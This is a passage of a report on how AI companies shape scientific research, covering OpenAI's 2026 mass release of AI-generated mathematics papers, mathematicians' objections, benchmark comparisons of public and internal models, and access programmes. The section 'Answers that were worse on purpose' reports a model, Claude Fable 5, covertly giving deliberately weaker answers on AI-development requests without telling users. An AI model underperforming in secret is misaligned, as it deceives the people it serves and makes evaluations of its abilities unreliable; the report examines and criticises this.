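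In physics and mathematics, the average difference between papers hardly changed. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike, especially after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licences, publishing details and authors' roles. After Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to flat. Computer science papers did become more alike, at a nearly steady rate from 2015, long before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on deep learning and later generative AI.

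That result is compatible with the earlier finding that AI research became more diverse until about 2017. A discipline can narrow because more of its members work on AI, while those members apply AI to a wider range of problems. By 2024, AI made up 41% of computer science publications, according to Stanford HAI.

Bekkerman and colleagues' result is also compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding. Bekkerman and colleagues compare one year with another, whereas Hao and colleagues compare users of AI with everybody else, and a small group can converge on similar topics without much effect on the whole field. An average over random pairs of papers also changes little when a topic becomes crowded. As an invented example, if a fashionable topic grows from 5% of a field to 10%, the chance that two random papers are both about it rises only from 0.25% to 1%. If such pairs score 0.70 and all others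 score 0.95, the field's average falls by about 0.002, which would be hard to see on a chart.

It therefore seems likely that scientists who use AI concentrate on data-rich topics but have not yet narrowed the natural sciences much. The effect could grow as more scientists adopt AI, unless the tools change.

### Better tools might widen the search

Research that uses AI can be original even when many teams study the same topic. A hundred teams might each do something new with the same protein archive, for example. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited than other papers, although the result depends on how scientists use the AI. The most novel work about new objects of study tends to come from scientists who adapt AI to their field instead of just importing a tool.

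Most of the evidence comes from tools much weaker than today's. Hao and colleagues have data on decades of older machine learning but only a few years of large language models, and they call their results for the latest period preliminary. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that more capable systems might counteract the narrowing, for example by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Gans's model of how AI could change what scientists study. In the model, AI fills in gaps between things scientists already know. A moderately good AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when the AI is good enough.

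If Gans is right, the narrowing may end as tools improve, but not for everyone at once. Companies with strong internal models could start exploring unfamiliar questions sooner, while researchers with older models would still have good reason to stick to familiar ones.

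## How OpenAI chose about 4,000 mathematics problems, and how mathematicians responded

In 2026 OpenAI picked about 4,000 mathematical problems, ran an internal model on them and published hundreds of answers. It needed no outside grant, panel or permission for any of this. This makes mathematics a more direct test of company influence than AI research, where it is hard to tell whether companies steered academics or academics followed the methods that worked.

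Mathematicians organise much of their work around open problems, which are precise, published questions that nobody has yet answered. A famous one shows students what is worth learning and gives everyone a way to judge new methods. Open problems are also good tests for AI models, because there is no existing answer for a model to have memorised.

### A warning in June

OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it tests its models on open problems while developing them. In May 2026, during one such test, an unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that the news shocked many mathematicians.

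Some mathematicians were already writing a response to the spread of AI proofs. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others had met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body, endorsed it, and the declaration's website lists more than 2,600 signatories.

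Alper and colleagues see a risk that researchers will pick questions because they suit automation, rather than because experts think them deep. They also explain that mathematics attracts companies because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. A company can therefore generate vast numbers of problems, have its model attempt them and use the results of the checks as training feedback. Companies hope that a model trained this way will reason better about everything else. A company with that goal may care more about whether a problem makes good training material than about what its answer would mean to mathematicians.

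*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) counts 23 recommendations in the declaration. One is that mathematicians consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would meet their needs, even if using it meant a delay. Others are that funders support laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry, and that governments pay for public computing. None of the recommendations binds a company. Alper and colleagues point out that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions.

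### The Navier–Stokes problem

In August OpenAI published ten more results, including a new example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that mathematics has many open problems that nobody has tackled directly for years, so language models can try new arguments on them. Corporate attention is most welcome on problems like these, because no mathematician is beaten to a result.

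The next problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August and announced on 8 September that the model had solved the problem. The company had run about 10,000 agents at once, at a cost of millions of dollars.

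A dispute over credit began almost immediately. According to MIT Technology Review's *What OpenAI’s latest controversy tells us about the future of math*, critics alleged that OpenAI used uncredited work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw transcripts of their work.

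Whoever is right, the episode is evidence against the hope that rival companies will work on different questions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been working on the same famous problem, or closely related ones. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes AI companies racing to solve the best-known problems to show what their models can do. Solving a famous problem is good advertising for any company, so competition can lead rivals to choose the same one.

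### The medallists' objection

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the statement. He had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed the statement within two weeks.

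The medallists argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. It used to be a reliable proxy because solving a famous problem usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If a company publishes a model's answer and moves on to the next problem, mathematicians may get the answer without absorbing the ideas. The medallists fear that an ever faster supply of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground".

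They also say that mathematicians often suggest problems to students mainly to build their skills. A company with a list of open problems cannot know which ones a supervisor has set aside for a student, and the student gains little from a problem once a model has solved it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will seem weaker over time. In his reply, included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that relied on computers, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. It may take many people to interpret an AI system's proof, but that was already true of some human proofs. Nguyen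 may well be right that mathematicians can come to understand the answers later, but his reply doesn't address who should pick the problems.

### An advisory group with no power to decide

OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems "across most areas of mathematics". It announced the results without giving details, and published them 15 days later. In between, anyone working on a well-known problem had to decide whether to continue without knowing if OpenAI already had the answer. In Polanyi's account, scientists coordinate by watching each other fit pieces into a puzzle, but here they couldn't see which problems had been solved.

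OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The resulting Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which offers advice to any AI company. Its members take no payment and have no decision-making power at any company.

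In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. He concedes that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he had signed the medallists' statement, which called on companies to address the problem, and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to talk when one of them asked. The group also included Gowers, who had declined to sign the statement. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's article, doubted that advice would help, since a company that cared about academic standards could have hired mathematicians to explain them.

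The group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Before recommending anything about publication, it asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. According to the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), the group also said that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

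The rest of the advice is for companies that continue anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should release it promptly, cite earlier work, write it up readably and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing nonprofit institutions should distribute that money, because the group does not want AI companies to direct how mathematicians study the results. The group also wants companies to document how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve.

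Even before the largest release, the dispute was therefore partly about who should choose the problems. If the companies had stopped as requested, the choice would have returned to people outside them, at least until those people could use the same models. Under the fallback advice, the company would still choose the problems but would let everyone else see how it chose them.

### What came out on 6 October

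A week later, OpenAI released 722 papers, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyse in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI sorted the results into 372 families, each about one problem or a group of related ones. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check them. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians were asking about.

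| Release of 6 October | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Families with a full solution | 63%, or about 234 |
| Families with special cases solved | 27%, or about 100 |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Other proofs that needed repairs | 14 |
| Average compute per result | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |

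The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the centre line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. This does not prove the hypothesis, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did it would instantly win a Fields Medal.

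Most results needed far less effort than the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said that they came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The zeta result was an exception to the company's standard procedure and probably took much more compute.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each family of results. That excludes the cost of training the model. Many public funders could have paid that much and asked mathematicians to draw up the list of problems, but the model was not for sale. OpenAI could choose the problems mainly because it alone could use the model, and less because of its larger budget.

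### How the problems got onto the list

OpenAI followed some of the Advisory Group's recommendations and declined others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring alternatives hosted by mathematicians |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
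| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for 42% of families and promised more |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems tried |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement |
| Help to pay for human understanding, through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

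The announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions statistics on attempted problems but not the criteria for attempting them. Two days after the release, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had shared neither its selection method nor its failure rates. He was only partly right about failures, because subtracting the 372 families of results from the roughly 4,000 problems attempted gives an estimate of about 3,600 failures. The estimate is rough, since one family may settle several problems.

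The total is hard to interpret without knowing how the problems were selected. Suppose a company publishes 40 results in group theory and four in statistics. It may have tried 400 problems in each field and found statistics harder for its model, or it may have tried 400 in group theory and only 40 in statistics. The published results would look the same, but in the first case the model's abilities decided which field got more answers, and in the second the company's choice of problems did.

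OpenAI's success rates point to the same difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that the rate was 45% in an earlier announcement and about 9% in October. The October list may have been harder, the earlier one may have contained more problems that suited the model, or OpenAI may have counted successes differently.

The best outside evidence of how OpenAI chose the problems is how well known the solved ones are. Leech and colleagues counted among them 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote that the section on that subject contained almost all of the field's major open problems. This suggests that OpenAI began with problems that were already famous among mathematicians. It is still unclear how the company chose the rest, and whether it left out areas where proofs are hard to check.

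A company that wanted outside help choosing problems had an example to follow. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed for importance. Even this set favours some questions over others, because it includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Even its lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams to have worked on it. Lipshitz's question about knots, which three students turned down, would probably not have qualified. Letting mathematicians choose the problems would make the choice more legitimate in their eyes, but it would not necessarily help unfashionable questions.

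### Reasons to continue and reasons to stop

OpenAI says it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists. It also says it is working to release the model behind the October results, and it has offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best public models. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model tried the 4,000 problems during testing, which would make the new mathematics a by-product of that testing.

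Companies need to test models on open problems, which measure something that old exam questions cannot, but that need doesn't explain why OpenAI had to use so many problems or choose them by itself. A company could learn nearly as much about what a model can do by testing it on a few hundred problems that mathematicians had nominated. The larger number is easier to justify if the aim is to advance mathematics, but then mathematicians have a stronger claim to help set priorities.

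The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched in September, rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject. AHM (2026) stated that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The statement is true in the sense that no mathematical body had commissioned the work, but mathematicians publish open problems partly in the hope that somebody will solve them. Wu had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle one of these problems, a question about an infinite structure called Thompson's group F. He supposed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing time.

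Other mathematicians were impressed, whatever they thought of the company. Tim Santens had considered the zeta result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two very different proofs in the release used a technique he was fond of and drew on two papers that had developed it. He concluded that mathematicians should expand their idea of what they do instead of retreating to what AI cannot yet do. These reactions come from people who chose to write to a blog, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view is among mathematicians.

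A boycott would have a limited effect on which problems OpenAI chooses. The company needs mathematicians to explain its results and give them prestige, but it already has the published literature and employs mathematicians. Mathematicians who cooperate have some influence, though so far more over how OpenAI publishes its results than over which problems it tries.

### Old questions and new ones

The October release mostly answered questions that mathematicians had already posed. For example, one paper extends Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, which asked for a procedure to tell whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no such procedure exists, but the same question about fractions stayed open. OpenAI's model settled it by avoiding a step that had blocked other mathematicians. The company decided when to answer a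 question that mathematicians already considered important.

Choosing which old questions to answer still affects which new ones people ask. A mathematician who had spent years on Thompson's group F now needs another problem, perhaps one that the new proof suggests. Others may start from the zeta result, as four more papers in the same release already do. Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives them structure and long-term goals. OpenAI used up part of that resource in a few weeks, and only mathematicians can say which new problems deserve to replace the solved ones.

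Checking the papers also takes time that mathematicians could have spent on their own questions. If a specialist needed two weeks for each paper, an invented but modest figure, reading all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Wilton expects to spend months on those in his own field. A mathematician who refuses to read them risks working on a problem that is already solved.

OpenAI's promised workshops could have a similar effect. If the company pays for conferences on the results it considers major, mathematicians will have an incentive to study those results first. The Advisory Group proposed that independent institutions distribute the money. This would reduce the company's influence, although the money would still go towards understanding problems that a company chose.

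So far, OpenAI has had much more control over which existing questions get answered than over which new ones mathematicians pose. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that deciding what the good conjectures should be is part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians would lose some of that control if models also began to propose conjectures and companies chose which to pursue before anyone else had seen them.

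### Who will pose the next problems

Alper and colleagues warn that the threats from AI often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians. They worry that universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, along with work on the kinds of problems AI can handle. That would put researchers who cannot get the tools or do not want to use them at a disadvantage.

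After the October release, Henry Bradford wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that he worried most about the next generation. It takes a lot of time and effort to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and he fears that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to try. If many of them gave up, there would be fewer mathematicians to judge which of a model's results matter and to decide what to ask next.

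Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss the future of the field. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends prioritizing training and funding for young researchers, and changing what universities reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. A department could, for instance, give a young mathematician more credit for a fruitful conjecture or a clear explanation of an AI proof, and less for solving a problem a model could have solved. The participants also want partnerships with companies, provided that mathematicians guide them.

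### What mathematics cannot show about laboratories

The medallists and the Association for Human Mathematics present mathematics as a test case for other professions. It is a good test case for theoretical computer science and other subjects in which a calculation can settle the question, but a poorer one for laboratory sciences, where a company needs more than a list of questions and a model to make much progress.

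OpenAI could try 4,000 problems without anyone's cooperation because the questions were public and the work ran on its own chips. A company that wanted to answer the parasitologist's question would need parasites, animals and eventually patients, and approval from ethics committees and regulators. Hospitals, universities and governments control much of this, so they could refuse to take part or bargain over which diseases to study. Each test would also cost more. At $10,000 an experiment, the invented figure used earlier for biology, one experiment on each of 4,000 ideas would cost $40 million, at least ten times the estimated bill for the mathematics. A company would therefore have to be much more selective, and its choices would matter more.

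Companies would also have more reason to keep answers secret in medicine. The zeta result has no practical use, according to Leech and colleagues, so OpenAI had little to gain by hiding it and much publicity to gain by releasing it. A company with a new drug has a product and a lead over its rivals to protect, so the mathematics release may make private research look more open than it would be in medicine.

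Mathematicians could also tell quite easily what OpenAI had worked on, because they knew the famous problems by name and recognised the answers. But in biology, a company can study one protein in one disease without outsiders noticing that it has passed over a hundred others. A patient may die while a company works on a different disease, whereas no mathematician's health depends on whether a model tries Thompson's group F this year or next.

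## Who gets the strongest models, and who can withdraw them

OpenAI could choose its 4,000 mathematics problems by itself because nobody outside the company could use the model that solved them. Most scientists have to work with the models that companies sell or give away. Their freedom to pursue their own questions depends on how far those models lag behind the companies' internal ones, who qualifies for help with the cost, and whether a company or government can withdraw a model during a project.

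### Ten questions with hidden answers

The best measure of the lag comes from First Proof, a series of tests that a group of mathematicians began in February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one in about five pages or less but had not put the answers online, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Anyone could try the questions for a week. The test covers only the last stage of research, and Abouzaid and colleagues stress that it doesn't examine whether an AI system can choose a good question.

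Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of the ten statements in the team's own trials. Outsiders then solved one more using harnesses, programs that call models repeatedly and make them check each other's work. OpenAI's internal model seems to have solved five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent six, though experts disagree about one of those. Together the two companies solved as many as eight.

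Better models may not explain the whole gap between eight and three. Google said nobody had helped its system. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests themselves in the second round, in June (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They admitted only public models and harnesses that call public models. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised proofs. These rules made the results more reliable but excluded internal models. A third round in October used similar rules, with penalties for wrong answers.

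| Round | System | Solved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Google DeepMind's Aletheia (internal effort) | 5 or 6 |
| February | OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| February | All public models and harnesses together | 3 |
| June | ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 or 7 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean, another outside harness | 4 |
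| October | Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize, a harness for the open-weight Kimi K3 | 0 |

The June scores come from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and the October ones from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege scored low partly because it declined to answer five of the problems.

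*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the marking changed. The first two can still be roughly compared. In June, public systems together solved seven problems, with proofs of up to eight pages. In February, the companies' internal efforts had solved about eight, with shorter proofs. Outsiders therefore seem to have taken about four months to reach the companies' February level.

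OpenAI's releases suggest a similar or shorter wait. Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that the company's ten August results came from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. By 2 October, GPT-6 Astra was public and First Proof could test it. But by then OpenAI had a newer internal model, and on 6 October it released 722 papers from that model.

Kimi K3's result weakens the hope that a downloaded model could replace a private one. First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers found Kimi K3 generally less capable than the leading private model of the previous December. A better harness might have helped, but Kimi K3 solved nothing with this one, at a cost of about $2,000.

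### The price of trying harder

Public models can do more for people who can afford to run them longer. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, whose builders include mathematicians in Zurich and Aarhus, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra answers cost about $926 each. In June, some attempts cost almost $1,000 and produced a wrong answer. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, worries that future grant proposals will need large budgets to buy tokens from technology companies.

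ProofCouncil also shows how much outsiders depend on AI companies. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one of them withdrew its models, the builders could adapt the harness to use the other two companies' models, but all three companies keep their weights private.

Outsiders have used public models on questions they picked themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a search for a new, purely algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry that mathematicians had proved decades earlier by other means. Three mathematicians tried GPT-6 Astra Pro through its website, but it failed even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos, a harness using GPT-6 Astra, then found a proof in just under 20 hours with no human help. It established 273 intermediate facts,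 but the proof needed only four of them. When experts gave it hints at the start, it took under 12 hours.

*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a team used AI agents to turn the proof of the conjecture into code that a computer can check. The team spent about $20,000 on AI subscriptions and $5,000 on servers, which is about the size of a small research grant. Many university departments could afford that for a project they cared about, but few graduate students could.

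Public models do worse on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. OpenAI's internal model produced results on about 9% of its 4,000 problems, but the two lists may differ greatly in difficulty, so the percentages don't measure the gap between the models.

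### A lottery, then a queue

On 29 July, OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 academic researchers through 2027. Each would get a year of service roughly equal to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). A year of that plan costs $2,400 at list price. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, one of the company's best at the time.

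Demand soon exceeded the 10,000 places OpenAI had planned for the summer. The company had received more than 13,000 applications by 10 August, according to an update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Each applicant could bring four collaborators, so the applications represented up to 65,000 people. OpenAI decided to fill the places by lottery among eligible applicants. If every applicant had been eligible and brought four collaborators, about 15% of these people would have got in.

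In November the company doubled its target and changed the terms, as OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* explains.

| | July offer | November offer |
|---|---|---|
| Places planned | 100,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| How OpenAI fills them | Lottery for the first 10,000 | First come, first served, for 50,000 new grants |
| Service | Roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan with lower limits |
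| People per grant | Up to five, from one institution | Up to three, from any academic institutions |
| Length | One year | Up to 12 months |

More scientists can now take part, but each new grant provides less. A July grant with all five places filled was worth up to $12,000 at list price, which would have covered more than half of the Poincaré team's subscriptions. The newer grants are better suited to someone who reads papers, writes code and tries out ideas than to a team running agents for days. For heavier work, R&D World mentions a separate OpenAI scheme that gives qualifying projects credit to call the company's models from their own software.

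With a lottery or a queue, nobody at OpenAI has to judge whether a question is worth asking. A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, while a queue favours people who hear about the offer early and have their paperwork ready. For an unfashionable question, either may be better than a panel of experts, who could turn it down for the same reasons three students turned down Lipshitz's knot problem.

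OpenAI said in July that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". Ten weeks later it published answers to hundreds of mathematics problems it had chosen itself. The access programme fits the statement much better than that release does.

### Who qualifies, and what OpenAI learns

The rules for applicants narrow the range of questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits applications to research faculty and postdoctoral researchers at eligible institutions in supported countries. Applicants must have published work related to their field in the past three years. The listed fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics.

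The parasitologist would probably qualify as a biologist, but an anthropologist studying why families in one village keep catching the parasite might not, because the list includes no social sciences. Independent researchers and scientists at charities cannot apply, and a doctoral student would have to join somebody else's grant. These limits favour people who already have a position and a record, as many public grants do. A 12-month grant would cover only a third of a three-year project, and the offer does not guarantee renewal.

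The programme does little for scientists who study AI models themselves. Axios notes many of them want the weights and training data, which OpenAI does not provide. A researcher can ask a private model thousands of questions but may still be unable to examine how it arrives at its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic say keeping weights private helps prevent misuse.

By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what participants share, but it may study how they use ChatGPT, combine those records with public data and publish the results in aggregate. It has already done so in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, explains that an automated classifier sorted the messages and that the researchers saw its labels but not the messages. A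 company could learn from such labels alone which kinds of work scientists want help with.

Liao and colleagues also found that about 68% of the scientists used the tools to explore or refine research ideas. In 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific question, and in another 36% the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea. But in 23% the scientist asked it to propose research questions. A company can therefore leave scientists free to choose their questions while its model still influences which ones they consider. OpenAI's own researchers produced these figures by studying people who volunteered for the programme, so other scientists may ask for suggestions less often. The study doesn't show how many of the proposed questions scientists pursued.

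### Other ways in

Google DeepMind offers independent scientists laboratory money as well as Co-Scientist. A free subscription doesn't cover laboratory costs, so the parasitologist might value the money more than a better chatbot. The offer also favours questions for which Co-Scientist can propose a hypothesis and a laboratory can test it. A mathematician would have no use for the laboratory money, and a historian of medicine would have little.

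Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. Glasswing's purpose was cybersecurity, so it favoured that topic by design. Choosing partners individually makes sense for a model that could help criminals, but it gives the company far more discretion than a lottery would.

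A few outsiders can also use models that are not on sale, if the owner agrees. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). A university group with the same question could not simply have bought the same model.

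### Answers that were worse on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It belonged to the Mythos family, which the company had at first considered too dangerous to release because the models were so good at finding flaws in software. When its filters detected a risky request about hacking or biology, Fable 5 passed the user to a weaker model and displayed a notice. It still answered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, but gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user.

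Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the discovery of the limit to one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and quotes it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the limit to anyone who read that paragraph, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the documentation did not disclose it at all.

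Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said that enforcing the restriction this way avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. A hidden limit is harder to evade than a visible one, because users who don't know a filter has caught their request have no reason to rephrase it. But the 0.03% figure is an average across all traffic, including from people who use the model to write emails or plan holidays. A university group that studies how to train large models might run into the limit every day.

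A hidden limit on a model's answers does more damage to science than a refusal. Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method could work, and a hidden limit makes the model give her a deliberately poor answer. She may conclude that the method is bad and abandon a good question. If the model had refused, she could have asked a colleague or tried another company's model. Hidden limits also make comparisons between models unreliable, because a tester can't tell a weak model from a strong one that has been limited.

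The protest began within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also hold back people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

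By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible, so that users would know when the model refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. The company kept the limit, so it still decided which kinds of AI research its best public model would support.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and he objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. His *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* argues that science advances when many independent people test each other's ideas, so it cannot progress inside a few companies. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards, after checking who they are. This would let outsiders do the restricted research, but Anthropic would still decide who counted as a researcher.

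Visible filters cause trouble too. In a comment on Lambert's article, a researcher who builds language models for genomic data wrote that they wouldn't even try to talk to Fable. Another complaint there was that the filter had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. Two complaints don't show how often this happened, but Anthropic had warned that its filters would block some harmless requests at first.

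Even a very accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten in a million biology requests come from somebody who wants to cause harm. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would stop about ten dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. That could still be worth it if one of the ten might have led to an epidemic. But most of the harmless requests it stopped would come from fields where ordinary work resembles dangerous work, such as parasitology.

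### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader limit, effectively banning Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the order blocked use by foreign nationals and that Anthropic took both models offline to comply. American scientists therefore lost access as well.

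On 26 June, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline until 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Only about 20 customers could use it at first. The administration approved all of them, and OpenAI did not name them.

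OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and by 29 July it was offering GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to academics. But the government still helped choose who could use the most sensitive models. Constantin reported on 18 July that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but the report's sources disputed that.

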